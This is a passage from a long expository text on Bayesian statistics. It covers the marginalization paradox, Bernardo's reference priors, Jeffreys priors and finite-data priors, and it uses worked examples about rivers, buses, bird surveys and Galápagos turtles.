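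A wide proper prior has almost the same effect. If each mean has a normal prior with variance 1,000, the posterior mean of $T$ is 299.5 instead of 300. That prior would be reasonable if the true means were that scattered, because $T$ would then be around 100,000 and an error of 200 would be small beside the posterior standard deviation of about 630. The error is serious when the true means are roughly the same size as the noise, which is when a careful analysis matters most.

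Even the 100 individual estimates can be improved if the goal is to reduce their total squared error. Stein showed in 1956 that with three or more means, some other estimator has a smaller expected total squared error than the measurements themselves, whatever the true means are.

### The marginalization paradox

In the examples so far, a prior gave answers that conflicted with the truth in repeated sampling. Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek showed in 1973 that an improper prior can also lead two Bayesians to conflicting posteriors from what looks like the same information. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) works through a simple case that Stone and Dawid published in 1972.

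In terms of floods, the case involves two rivers. The second floods at an unknown rate $\phi$, the first floods $\theta$ times as often, and we want to infer $\theta$. Two hydrologists agree on a proper prior $\pi(\theta)$ and a flat prior for $\phi$. The data are one waiting time for a flood on each river, $x$ on the first and $y$ on the second, and their ratio is $z = y/x$.

The first hydrologist uses both waits. She multiplies the two exponential densities and integrates over $\phi$:

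$$\int_0^\infty \theta\phi^2 e^{-\phi(\theta x + y)}\,d\phi = \frac{2\theta}{x^3(\theta+z)^3}$$

The factor $2/x^3$ cancels when she scales the posterior, so her posterior is proportional to $\theta\pi(\theta)/(\theta+z)^3$. It depends on the waits only through $z$.

Her colleague hears only the ratio $z$. Speeding up or slowing down both rivers together changes both waits by the same factor, so the distribution of $z$ doesn't involve $\phi$. *Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) derives the density of $z$ as $\theta/(\theta+z)^2$. His posterior is therefore proportional to $\theta\pi(\theta)/(\theta+z)^2$, whereas hers has $(\theta+z)^3$ in the denominator.

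Suppose they both started with equal odds on $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = 10$, and the two waits are equal, so $z = 1$. She gives a probability of 5.7% that the first river floods ten times as often, while he gives 24.8%. She would have given 5.7% for any two equal waits, so knowing their lengths seems to have given her no information that he lacks. He can't reconcile the answers by changing his prior for $\theta$, because the change he would need varies with $z$.

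This can't happen with a proper prior for $\phi$. His posterior is then an average of the posteriors she would reach for different values of $x$, given $z$, so if hers are all the same, his must match them. Kass and Wasserman reproduce the proof.

Jaynes defended improper priors. In *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), he blamed the contradiction on bad notation and careless use of infinity. He argued that the two Bayesians condition on different prior information, which their formulas don't show. More generally, he insisted that analysts calculate with finite quantities and take a limit only as the last step.

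Wallstrom, in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, thinks Jaynes was right about infinity but less successful in tracing the disagreement to prior information. He locates the error in the first hydrologist's last step, from "my answer doesn't depend on $x$" to "this is the answer given $z$ alone". To take that step, she has to sum over all values of $x$. With the flat prior on $\phi$, the sum contains the factor $\int dx/x^2$, which diverges near zero. She then has to cancel this infinite factor from the top and bottom of a fraction, which is no more legitimate here than in ordinary arithmetic.

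Jaynes's advice supports the second hydrologist. Let $\phi$ be flat between 0 and a large upper bound $M$. The distribution of $z$ doesn't involve $\phi$, so his 24.8% is exactly right for every $M$. Her answer approaches 5.7% if $x$ stays fixed while $M$ grows. But under that prior most rates are of the same order as $M$, so typical waits are around $1/M$, and for waits that short 5.7% is a poor approximation. The flat prior over whole numbers failed in the same way.

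Critics have used such arguments to dismiss the paradox, and Stone, Dawid and Zidek answer one of these attempts in *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?* Both sides accept the algebra. The practical warning applies whichever side is right, because an analyst who follows the usual formula with both waits will report 5.7%.

Replacing the flat prior on $\phi$ with $1/\phi$ changes the cube to a square, and the hydrologists then agree. Jeffreys's determinant rule makes this replacement automatically, because it gives $1/(\theta\phi)$ for two independent rivers. In the normal model, however, his preferred independence prior, $1/\sigma$, produces the paradox for the signal-to-noise ratio $\mu/\sigma$, while the prior he rejected, $1/\sigma^2$, avoids it. An analyst therefore needs one prior to get the right degrees of freedom for $\mu$ and another to get consistent answers about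 $\mu/\sigma$.

### Is the rule ever satisfactory?

In their later chapter, Berger and colleagues write that they know of no multiparameter example in which anyone has verified that the determinant rule is satisfactory. They find its priors either too diffuse, as with the hundred means, or too concentrated, as with the thousand categories. In *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña (2015) also warn of "unsettling paradoxes in some cases".

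That verdict is slightly too broad if it covers every question about every model. For the two rivers, the determinant rule gives upper limits with exactly the right coverage for either flood rate and for their ratio. It does so because the problem splits into two separate one-parameter problems, the kind the rule handles well. The rule isn't guaranteed to give good answers about other combinations of the rates.

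Kass and Wasserman take the milder view that the rule is reasonable with large samples. The normal model also fits this view, since its coverage error nearly vanishes by a hundred measurements. But they judge a sample's size relative to the number of parameters, so their view does not cover the laboratory with its thousand samples, the bird survey or Stein's means, which all have at most a few observations per parameter.

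Newer work has tested these priors by how well they guide decisions. In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, and must balance trying options against using the best one found so far. Thompson sampling, a popular method, draws an average for each option from its posterior and picks the option with the highest draw. In *The Choice of Noninformative Priors for Thompson Sampling in Multiparameter Bandit Models*, Lee, Chiang and Sugiyama (2023) studied rewards with an unknown mean and spread. For normal rewards, Thompson sampling achieves the slowest possible long-run growth in expected losses with a prior flat in $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but not with the priors $1/\sigma$ and $1/\sigma^2$.

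The reason is again overconfidence in small samples. If the best option's first few rewards happen to be low and close together, its posterior can become so narrow that the algorithm almost stops trying it. The flat prior gives $n-2$ degrees of freedom, so the posterior has heavier tails and the algorithm keeps trying the option. But the flat prior's success depends on the scale. A prior flat in $\mu$ and $1/\sigma$ fails because, in terms of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, it is the Jeffreys prior $1/\sigma^2$. Lee and colleagues restore optimal performance for both invariant priors by setting a minimum on the estimated spread and lowering that minimum as data accumulate.

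The prior $1/\sigma$ thus gives exact coverage for the mean but still guides these decisions badly, so even a fixed model may have no prior that is best for every purpose. Berger and colleagues spent years looking for a general way to construct one prior for all the quantities in a model, but they concede in their *Rejoinder to Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) that they were not going to find it. Their usual method, the reference prior, instead starts from the quantity the analyst wants to learn about.

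## Reference priors and missing information

In 1979 Bernardo proposed choosing the prior that leaves the most to be learned from the experiment. For a regular model with one unknown parameter, his method produces the Jeffreys prior. It gives a reason for using that prior other than invariance, and it works in some models where Jeffreys's rule does not apply.

### Expected information

Bernardo measured learning by how far the posterior moves from the prior. His measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which appeared earlier as an average log-likelihood ratio. For any two densities $p$ and $q$ it is

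$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(\theta)\log\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

The divergence is zero if the densities are the same and positive otherwise. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

Nobody knows before the experiment which posterior will result, so the calculation averages over the data that the prior predicts. Let $p(\theta)$ be the prior and $m(x)=\int f(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$ the predicted distribution of the data. The expected information is

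$$G(p)=\int m(x)\int p(\theta\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(\theta\mid x)}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta\,dx$$

Lindley proposed this measure of an experiment in 1956, though he also objected to priors that depend on the experiment. Engineers call the measure mutual information, and its largest possible value for a communication channel is the channel's capacity.

Someone who is certain of $\theta$ expects to learn nothing, and a sharper prior generally leaves less to learn. Maximizing $G$ therefore tends to rule out sharp priors, but it doesn't always give the prior that contains the least information. A coin with an unknown probability $\theta$ of heads is an example, and the table gives the expected information in bits.

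| Prior | One toss | Two tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Jeffreys | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Best for that number of tosses | 1.00 | 1.09 |

The best prior for one toss puts half its weight on $\theta=0$ and half on $\theta=1$. The toss then reveals $\theta$ exactly, but only because the prior gives no weight to coins that can land either way. For two tosses, the best prior puts 44% of its weight on $\theta=0$, 44% on $\theta=1$ and 12% on $\theta=1/2$. Anyone who used it and saw one head and one tail would become certain that the coin was fair.

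A prior can leave a great deal to be learned and still strongly favor some values over others. *Inferential Models* (2026) argues that the usefulness of reference priors should be distinguished from the stronger claim that they supply objective prior knowledge. In *Reference Analysis*, Bernardo calls the method objective only in the sense that its results depend solely on the assumed model and the data.

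### Repeating the experiment without limit

Bernardo avoided these peculiar priors by imagining the whole experiment repeated $k$ times and letting $k$ go to infinity. If an investigator plans twelve trials, each repetition has twelve trials. The repetitions serve only to choose the prior, which she then applies to her real data.

Unlimited repetitions of the experiment would reveal $\theta$ exactly, so the information we expect from them measures everything that someone with a given prior doesn't yet know about $\theta$. Bernardo called this the missing information. The reference prior is the prior that maximizes it.

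For a continuous parameter the missing information is infinite, because an exact value has infinitely many digits. Two priors can still be compared by the difference between their expected information after $k$ repetitions, which usually settles down as $k$ grows. Bernardo's original treatment was largely informal on such points. Berger and colleagues gave a rigorous definition for one parameter in 2009. Write $G_k$ for the expected information from $k$ repetitions. A prior $p$ maximizes the missing information if, for every rival prior $q$ and every bounded range of $\theta$,

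$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\left[G_k(p_0)-G_k(q_0)\right]\ge 0$$

where $p_0$ and $q_0$ are the two priors cut off outside the range and rescaled to a total of 1. A reference prior must have this property and also pass the earlier test for a permissible prior.

Berger and colleagues normally admit only priors that are continuous and positive everywhere, which excludes priors concentrated on isolated points. Because the definition of a reference prior covers every bounded range, hydrologists who narrow the range of possible flood rates can keep the same prior and cut it off at the new limits.

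### An explicit formula

The definition makes it possible to check a candidate but doesn't say how to find one. Berger and colleagues supply a formula, and rearranging the expected information shows where it comes from:

$$G_k(p)=\int p(\theta)\log\frac{f_k(\theta)}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta,\qquad f_k(\theta)=\exp\left\{\int f(t_k\mid\theta)\,\log p(\theta\mid t_k)\,dt_k\right\}$$

Here $t_k$ is the data from all $k$ repetitions, or a sufficient statistic for them. The function $f_k(\theta)$ is the geometric mean of the posterior density at $\theta$, taken over the data that could arise if $\theta$ were the true value.

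If $f_k$ were a fixed function with total mass $c$, then $G_k(p)$ would equal $\log c$ minus the divergence of $p$ from $f_k/c$. It would be largest when that divergence is zero, which means when $p$ is proportional to $f_k$. In fact $f_k$ depends on $p$ through the posterior, but the dependence fades as data accumulate. One can therefore calculate $f_k$ from almost any convenient starting prior $p^*$ and take the limit:

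$$p(\theta)=\lim_{k\to\infty}\frac{f_k(\theta)}{f_k(\theta_0)}$$

Dividing by the value at some fixed point $\theta_0$ removes the part of $f_k$ that grows with $k$.

A bus runs exactly every $\theta$ minutes. A traveller who doesn't know the timetable arrives at a random moment and waits $x$ minutes, so $x$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $\theta$. This is the model for which the curvature formula gave negative Fisher information.

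Imagine $k$ such visits. Only the longest wait, $t$, matters for learning about $\theta$, and its density is $kt^{k-1}/\theta^k$ for $t$ between 0 and $\theta$. With a flat starting prior and at least two visits, the posterior density for $\theta$ above $t$ is $(k-1)\,t^{k-1}/\theta^k$, and its logarithm is

$$\log(k-1)+(k-1)\log t-k\log\theta$$

If the true interval is $\theta$, then $\log t$ averages $\log\theta-1/k$. Putting this in leaves a constant minus $\log\theta$, so

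$$f_k(\theta)=\frac{(k-1)\,e^{-(k-1)/k}}{\theta}$$

The ratio $f_k(\theta)/f_k(\theta_0)$ is $\theta_0/\theta$ for every $k \ge 2$, so its limit is the same and the reference prior is proportional to $1/\theta$. Starting from a power of $\theta$ instead of the flat prior changes only the constant.

Suppose the traveller waits 6 minutes. The posterior density is $6/\theta^2$ for intervals above 6 minutes, which gives a 50% probability that the interval is under 12 minutes and a 95% probability that it is under 2 hours. The 95% upper limit is always twenty times the wait. It is too low only when the traveller arrives in the last twentieth of the interval before a bus, so its coverage is exactly 95%.

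### Why the answer is usually the Jeffreys prior

In a regular model, the posterior after many repetitions is close to a normal curve with variance $1/(kI(\theta))$, where $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information. The centre of the curve misses the true value by a random amount with about the same variance. The logarithm of the posterior density at the true value then averages $\tfrac12\log\frac{kI(\theta)}{2\pi}-\tfrac12$, which means that

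$$f_k(\theta)\approx\sqrt{\frac{k\,I(\theta)}{2\pi e}}$$

Everything in the ratio cancels except $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$, leaving the Jeffreys prior. Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron proved that the argument holds under suitable regularity conditions.

If the Jeffreys prior $J$ is proper, the approximation also shows how much any other prior gives up. With $c=\int\sqrt{I(\theta)}\,d\theta$,

$$G_k(p)\approx\tfrac12\log\frac{k}{2\pi e}+\log c-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,J)$$

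Only the last term depends on the prior. For the coin, $c$ is $\pi$, and the divergence of the flat prior from the Jeffreys prior is $\log\pi-1$, or 0.21 bits. A person with a flat prior therefore expects to learn about a fifth of a bit less than someone with the Jeffreys prior, however many tosses are to come. The total grows by about one bit each time the number of tosses quadruples.

This argument for the square root in Jeffreys's rule depends on measuring learning by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The chi-square measure that Ghosh describes led to a different prior for the same coin. However, Baillie, Van Biesbroeck and Gauchy (2025) report in *Variational inference for approximate reference priors using neural networks* that the limit is still the Jeffreys prior for a family of measures between the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the same divergence with its two arguments swapped.

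Invariance follows from the definition of expected information. Converting $\theta$ to another scale $\varphi$ multiplies the prior and posterior densities by the same factor, $|d\theta/d\varphi|$. The formula for $G$ contains only the logarithm of their ratio, so the factor cancels. The prior that maximizes $G$ on one scale therefore maximizes it on every other scale after conversion. If the traveller thinks in buses per hour, $\varphi=60/\theta$, the method gives a prior proportional to $1/\varphi$, which is what $1/\theta$ becomes on that scale.

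Maximizing the entropy $-\int p\log p$ of the prior itself is simpler but does not give an invariant rule. The logarithm contains only one density, so the Jacobian factor from a change of variables does not cancel. Over a bounded range, the flat prior on whichever scale the analyst used maximizes the entropy.

### Computing a reference prior

When the integral for $f_k$ is too hard, Berger and colleagues estimate it by simulation. To find the prior at one value of $\theta$, their algorithm does the following:

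1. It simulates many data sets, each with $k$ repetitions, taking $\theta$ as the true value.
2. For each data set it calculates the posterior density at $\theta$, starting from an arbitrary prior such as a flat one.
3. It averages the logarithms of these densities and takes the exponential.

Repeating this over a grid of values traces out the prior.

They tried it on observations spread evenly between $\theta$ and $\theta^2$, using 1,000 data sets of 500 observations at each of nine values of $\theta$. From the nine results, they guessed that the prior was $1/(\theta-1)$. Once they had the exact formula, the results proved accurate to four decimal places, but the guess was wrong. The ratio of the true prior to the guess falls by about a quarter as $\theta$ goes from near 1 to very large values, but the two were hard to tell apart over the range they had computed.

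Another test used a triangular distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with its peak at an unknown point $\theta$. The curvature formula again gives negative information, so there is no Jeffreys prior. Simulated estimates of the reference prior at thirteen points fell almost exactly on a curve proportional to $1/\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$, which is also the prior for a coin's probability of heads. Berger and colleagues give a heuristic argument for this result but no proof.

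Evaluating a prior point by point takes a lot of computation when there are several parameters. Baillie and colleagues instead feed random numbers into a small neural network, treat its outputs as draws from a prior, and adjust the network to increase the expected information from a finite data set. In a four-category problem where the Jeffreys prior is known, the fitted prior put too much weight near the extremes. After 100 observations, the posteriors from the two priors were close. That is reassuring for the posterior, though the prior had little influence left with that much data.

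Their other main test concerned the chance that a structure fails in an earthquake of a given strength. One parameter, $\theta_2$, sets how gradually that chance rises as the shaking gets stronger. The Jeffreys prior behaves like $1/\theta_2$ near zero, so it has infinite mass there. If every failure in the data came from stronger shaking than every survival, the data can't rule out a perfectly sharp threshold, and the posterior is improper. The prior $1/\tau^2$ for the variation between schools had the same problem.

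*Properly constrained reference priors decay rates for efficient and robust posterior inference* (Van Biesbroeck, 2024) proposed maximizing the information subject to a constraint that makes the prior, or at least the posterior, proper. In the earthquake model, Baillie and colleagues used a constraint that in theory multiplies the Jeffreys density by $\theta_2^{1/4}$. With 50 observations in which failures and survivals overlapped, the posterior hardly changed. But any exponent between 0 and 4/3 would have satisfied the conditions for a proper prior, so the analyst must still make a judgement about small values of $\theta_2$, and the result depends on that choice when failures and survivals separate cleanly.

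### Should the prior depend on the amount of data?

Some physicists think Bernardo should not have taken the limit of infinitely many repetitions. In *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017) point out that nobody has unlimited data. They recommend the prior that maximizes expected information for the number of repetitions planned, even though that prior almost always puts all its probability on isolated points.

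The points arise because of a condition that the best prior has to meet. For each $\theta$, take the divergence of the predicted distribution $m(x)$ from the distribution that $\theta$ would produce:

$$D(\theta)=\int f(x\mid\theta)\log\frac{f(x\mid\theta)}{m(x)}\,dx$$

If $D$ were larger at one parameter value than at another that has prior weight, moving weight from the second to the first would increase the expected information. At the optimum, $D$ must therefore be equal wherever the prior has weight, and no larger anywhere else. In most models $D$ is too smooth to be constant over an interval unless it is constant everywhere, so it reaches its maximum only at separate points. With two tosses of a coin, $D$ is 1.09 bits when the probability of heads is 0, 1/2 or 1, but only 0.96 bits when it is 1/4.

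Favano, Baniasadi and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Binomial Channel* that the best prior for a coin is unique and symmetric, and that its points always include 0 and 1. For $n$ tosses, the number of points grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n\log\log n}$ and no faster than about $n/2$. In *An Improved Lower Bound on Support Size of Capacity-Achieving Inputs*, Baniasadi, Favano and colleagues (2026) showed that the predictions of the Jeffreys prior converge on those of the best prior. Their bound on the divergence is still almost two bits for a million tosses, so the guarantee is weak, but it means the choice between the two priors eventually stops mattering for predicting such data.

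A prior made of isolated points almost certainly gives the true value zero probability. Mattingly and colleagues accept this and compare it to rounding a measurement to as many digits as the experiment can resolve. The spacing between the points also shrinks faster than the measurement error, so the rounding becomes less noticeable as data accumulate. This is a fair reply when data are plentiful, but not after a single coin toss, when someone who sees a head becomes certain that every later toss will also be a head. The one-toss prior makes sense only if nobody will toss the coin again or use the result to predict anything.

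A further problem is that someone who planned ten tosses and then decides on ten more has to change the original prior, because the best prior for twenty tosses puts its probability on different points. The Jeffreys prior stays the same when more data of the same kind are added.

The case for the finite-data prior is much stronger in models with many parameters that the data can barely determine. Mattingly and colleagues give an example in which one parameter, $\vartheta$, runs from 0 to 1 and the data can resolve it into about 50 steps. The combined effects of the $n$ other parameters are proportional to $\vartheta$ and never exceed about one standard deviation of the noise. Jeffreys's determinant rule counts volume in all directions, including those the experiment can't measure, and gives $\vartheta$ the density $(n+1)\vartheta^n$. With 25 of these barely measurable parameters, the prior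 probability that $\vartheta$ is below one half is about one in 67 million. The finite-data prior treats the two ends of the range similarly.

Abbott and Machta (2023), in *Far from Asymptopia*, measured the damage with simulated radioactive decay. The signal was an average of exponential curves with unknown decay rates, observed at 26 points in time with the same noise level throughout. They fitted models with between 1 and 26 decay rates to the same observations. Adding more than about three rates makes almost no visible difference to the signal.

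With three rates, the Jeffreys prior gave a reasonable fit. With 26, its posterior's average prediction was more than 20 noise standard deviations from the best-fitting curve. The expected information fell below one bit, so someone who started from that prior could learn almost nothing from the experiment. The worst-case bias, which is the largest amount by which $D(\theta)$ exceeds the expected information at any $\theta$, was over 500 bits for the Jeffreys prior and zero, apart from numerical error, for the finite-data prior. The finite-data prior did not perform worse as the number of rates increased.

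More data would solve the problem in principle, but Abbott and Machta note that some parameter combinations in real scientific models have effects $10^{10}$ times smaller than the most important one. Measuring these combinations equally precisely would take $10^{20}$ times as many repetitions, because precision improves only with the square root of the number of repetitions. The problem was milder in more realistic models of enzyme reactions, where the worst-case bias of the Jeffreys prior was about 14 bits with three rate constants and 28 bits with eight. They do not consider the bias in the smaller model extreme.

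These experiments are good evidence against using a joint Jeffreys prior in large models. They don't show that the remedy has to be a prior made of isolated points, which is hard to compute. An ordinary log-normal prior on each decay rate also did better than the Jeffreys prior in the larger models, though it too got worse as rates were added. Abbott and Machta also didn't test the method that Bernardo recommended for several parameters. In 1979 he argued against maximizing the missing information about all of them jointly and proposed taking them in sequence, starting with the one the analyst cares about.

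## Choosing the parameter of interest

Jeffreys's determinant rule treats all the unknowns in a model alike. In the method that Bernardo and Berger developed, the analyst names a parameter of interest, the quantity they want to learn about. The other unknowns are nuisance parameters, which the model needs but the analyst isn't trying to learn about. If a naturalist wants to know how common one of 1,000 bird species is, the parameter of interest is that species' share of the population, and the shares of the other 999 species are nuisance parameters.

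### Deriving the prior in stages

Write $\theta$ for the parameter of interest and $\eta$ for the nuisance parameters. *Reference Analysis* builds the joint prior by using the one-parameter method twice:

1. Hold $\theta$ fixed, so that only $\eta$ is unknown, and find the reference prior $p(\eta\mid\theta)$.
2. Average the sampling model over that prior. The result, $\int f(x\mid\theta,\eta)\,p(\eta\mid\theta)\,d\eta$, is a new sampling model that contains only $\theta$.
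3. Find the prior $p(\theta)$ that maximizes the missing information about $\theta$ in the new model.
4. Multiply the two priors to get the joint prior, $p(\theta)\,p(\eta\mid\theta)$.

The averaging step needs a proper $p(\eta\mid\theta)$. If it is improper, the analyst restricts the nuisance parameters to a bounded range, carries out the steps, and then lets the range grow.

In the bird survey, the determinant rule gave the two species that the naturalist had seen less than 1% of the population between them. Suppose she now asks about the species she saw twice in three sightings, and $\theta$ is its share. With $\theta$ fixed, the only unknown is how the other 999 species divide up the rest. However they divide it, the number of sightings of her species follows a binomial distribution with probability $\theta$, so averaging over the possible divisions leaves an ordinary coin-tossing problem.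 The reference prior for that problem is the Jeffreys prior for a probability. After $x$ sightings in $n$, the posterior is

$$\text{Beta}\left(x+\tfrac12,\; n-x+\tfrac12\right)$$

however many other species there are. Its mean for her species is $2.5/4$, or 62.5%, which the determinant rule gave only when she grouped all the other species together.

The joint prior is the determinant prior multiplied by $(1-\theta)^{-499}$. The determinant rule gives more weight to small values of $\theta$ because they leave more room for the other 999 shares to vary, and the factor $(1-\theta)^{-499}$ cancels that extra weight.

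For regular models there is a general formula. Let $I_{\eta\eta}$ be the block of the Fisher information matrix that belongs to the nuisance parameters, and let $V_{\theta\theta}$ be the entry for $\theta$ in the inverse of the whole matrix. With $n$ observations, $V_{\theta\theta}/n$ is roughly the variance of the best estimate of $\theta$ when $\eta$ is unknown too. The two priors are

$$p(\eta\mid\theta)=\frac{\sqrt{\det I_{\eta\eta}}}{c(\theta)},\qquad p(\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\left\{-\tfrac12\int p(\eta\mid\theta)\,\log V_{\theta\theta}\,d\eta\right\}$$

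where $c(\theta)$ scales the first to a total of 1. The first is Jeffreys's rule for $\eta$ with $\theta$ held fixed. The second is a geometric average of $1/\sqrt{V_{\theta\theta}}$ over the nuisance parameters, and it is geometric because missing information is an average of logarithms.

The determinant of the whole information matrix equals $\det I_{\eta\eta}/V_{\theta\theta}$, so Jeffreys's determinant rule uses the same two quantities but doesn't divide by $c(\theta)$. As a result, a value of $\theta$ gains weight merely because it has more distinguishable nuisance values associated with it.

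Stein's hundred means show the difference. For a fixed value of $T$, the sum of the squared means, the means lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt T$ in 100 dimensions. The two-stage method makes the prior uniform in the radius and uniform over the surface of each sphere. The resulting density for $T$ is proportional to $T^{-1/2}$, instead of $T^{49}$ under the flat prior. In the earlier example, the true value of $T$ was 100 and the flat prior gave a posterior mean of 300. The new prior gives a posterior mean of about 101, with a standard deviation of about 25.

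Putting many nuisance parameters in one group can cause the error variance to be underestimated again. Suppose the laboratory that measured 1,000 samples twice each wants to estimate the mean of the first sample. If it groups the other 999 means with the standard deviation $\sigma$, the first step applies the determinant rule to the whole group. The resulting prior is proportional to $\sigma^{-1000}$, and the estimated error variance is about half its true value, as before.

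Berger and Bernardo's preferred version takes one parameter at a time. The analyst ranks the parameters by importance and derives a prior for the least important one given all the others. The analyst then averages that parameter out and repeats the process for the next one up, until reaching the most important. Each step involves a single unknown, a case where Jeffreys's rule works well. In the laboratory example, this method gives $1/\sigma$ whatever the ranking, and the estimated variance is about right. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be difficult to carry out. For the thousand species, the one-at-a-time and two-group versions give different joint priors but the same Beta posterior for the species of interest.

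### How far the invariance goes

The two-group method stays invariant as long as the question stays the same. The naturalist can replace her species' share with its odds, or any other one-to-one function of it, and her answers will agree. She can also relabel the nuisance parameters in any way that, together with $\theta$, identifies the same distributions. In the one-at-a-time version, she can re-express each parameter separately if she keeps the ranking. Where the method needs bounded ranges, she has to convert those to the new parameters too.

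The prior can change when the parameter of interest becomes a mixture of the old ones. For normal measurements with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the reference prior is $1/\sigma$ whether the analyst asks about $\mu$ or $\sigma$. Suppose the question concerns the signal-to-noise ratio $\varphi=\mu/\sigma$. In terms of $\varphi$ and $\sigma$, the information about $\sigma$ is $(2+\varphi^2)/\sigma^2$ and $V_{\varphi\varphi}$ is $1+\varphi^2/2$, so the formula gives

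$$p(\varphi,\sigma)\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{1+\varphi^2/2}}$$

The reference prior for the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, converted back to $\mu$ and $\sigma$, differs from both $1/\sigma$ and the determinant rule's $1/\sigma^2$. It also avoids the marginalization paradox that $1/\sigma$ produces for this ratio.

The choice of parameter of interest affects coverage too. Suppose a surveyor paces out the two sides of a small rectangular plot, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, once each, with a standard error of 1 metre. The reference prior is flat in $\alpha$ and $\beta$ if he wants to know one side, but proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha^2+\beta^2}$ if he wants to know the area. On a graph of $\alpha$ against $\beta$, curves of equal area are closer together where a side is long, so a flat prior gives each unit of area less mass there. The square root compensates for this by giving more weight to long sides.

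*Reference Analysis* compares the flat prior and the reference prior by simulation. The true area should lie below the posterior's 5% point in 5% of repetitions. For a plot of 1 metre by 1 metre, it did so in 2.4% of repetitions with the flat prior and 4.7% with the reference prior. The figures were 2.3% and 3.5% for 2 by 2 metres, and 3.7% and 4.6% for 5 by 5 metres. The reference prior was closer to 5% at all three sizes, though it did worst at 2 by 2 metres.

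### One set of data, two answers

In the 1980s, someone in the Galápagos Islands asked Bernardo about turtles. If all 225 turtles in a random sample from an isolated island differ in some way from those on the mainland, do all the turtles on the island differ in that way?

Suppose the island has 10,000 turtles. If the parameter of interest is the number of turtles with the trait, the reference prior gives every number from 0 to 10,000 the same probability. The posterior probability that all of them have it is then $226/10{,}001$, or 2.3%. If the parameter of interest is whether all of them have it, the reference prior puts half its mass on "yes" and spreads the other half over the remaining numbers. The posterior probability of "yes" is now 99.6%.

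The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the first posterior puts 99% probability on at least 98% of the turtles having the trait, but very little on all of them having it. Still, both analyses use the same sampling model and data, and no single person could hold both probabilities.

The main objection to choosing a different prior for each question is that a coherent person has one joint distribution for all the unknowns, and the answer to every question follows from it. Reference priors break this rule badly in the bird survey. If the naturalist asks about each of the 1,000 species in turn, the answers are 62.5% for the species she saw twice, 37.5% for the one she saw once, and 12.5% for each of the 998 she didn't see. These shares add up to 12,575% instead of 100%.

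In a comment published with the 2015 paper by Berger and colleagues, the statistician Judith Rousseau calls it disturbing to change the prior when the parameter of interest changes. She would ideally keep one prior and change only the loss function, which measures how serious different errors are.

Bernardo replies, as he did about stopping rules, that these priors are not meant as anyone's beliefs. *Reference Analysis* proposes them as conventions for scientists to agree on when reporting a particular quantity. Bernardo borrows a comparison with jurors, whom a court picks from people with no connection to the case so that the testimony will outweigh their prior ideas. Scientists who have opinions can publish their own posterior next to the reference posterior, and readers can see from the gap how much those opinions contributed.

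That is a good defence of a paper that reports one number, but it doesn't help people who have to act on several quantities at once. A conservation agency can't divide its budget among the species using shares that add up to 12,575%. It needs a joint distribution, and so does anyone who wants to predict the next observation.

### One prior for every question

Berger and colleagues therefore looked for a single prior that would give reasonable answers to all the natural questions about a model. Sometimes every parameter has the same reference prior, so no search is needed. For example, we can describe the grades in a class by the chance of an A, then the chance of a B for a student who doesn't get an A, and so on. Each of these chances gets the Jeffreys prior for a probability, in whatever order the analyst ranks them. But a shared reference prior can still work badly for some parameters.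 For two correlated normal variables, Berger and colleagues found an unusual set of five parameters that share one reference prior, which works badly for one of the means.

When the reference priors differ, the analyst can pick, from a family of candidates, the prior whose posteriors are closest on average to the separate reference posteriors. For a table with $m$ categories, Berger and colleagues considered priors that act like adding the same small number of observations, $a$, to every category. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the data that the reference priors predict. The best $a$ was about $0.8/m$ for every sample size and table they tried, from 10 categories to 1,000, and they rounded it to $1/m$.

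With 1,000 species, this prior adds one imaginary observation in total, where the determinant rule added 500. The posterior mean for a species seen $x$ times in three sightings is

$$\frac{x+0.001}{4}$$

which is about 0.50 for the species seen twice and 0.25 for the one seen once. The other 998 species share the remaining quarter, and everything adds up to 100%.

The drawback of coherence is that the answers to some individual questions change a lot. A particular unseen species now gets 0.025% of the population instead of 12.5%. The result still depends on how finely the naturalist divides the birds, though much less than under the determinant rule. If she groups all the other species together, the share of the one she saw twice rises from 50% to 62.5%.

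The prior also makes a strong assumption. Before any observations, it gives a 50% chance that the first two birds will belong to the same species. Someone who knows that most habitats hold dozens of fairly common species would reject that immediately. In another comment on the paper, Gauri Datta and Brunero Liseo reasonably argue that it is hopeless to look for a good automatic prior with three observations and about a thousand unknowns, and that the analyst seems to need some outside guidance.

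Berger and colleagues prefer a more flexible approach when the model has a natural family of proper priors. They treat $a$ as another unknown, rather than fixing it, and give it a reference prior, so that the data help to estimate how evenly the population is spread. The two approaches give different probabilities that the next bird will belong to a new species, calculated here for a very large number of possible species.

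| First three sightings | Prior with $a=1/m$ | $a$ unknown |
|---|---|---|
| All the same species | 25% | 10% |
| Two of one species, one of another | 25% | 36% |
| Three different species | 25% | 75% |

The second column ignores an obvious clue. Three different species in three sightings suggest a varied population, and the flexible prior picks that up.

The same approach works for Stein's hundred means. Berger and colleagues suppose that the means come from a normal distribution centred on zero, with an unknown spread that gets its own reference prior. The resulting prior is close to the one for the sum of squares, and they consider either satisfactory for the individual means too. Both pull each estimate towards zero, by about half in the earlier example. Siva Sivaganesan, a third commentator, asked what justifies zero as the centre. Nothing in the sampling model justifies it, so the analyst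 has to supply the reason.

### Climate sensitivity

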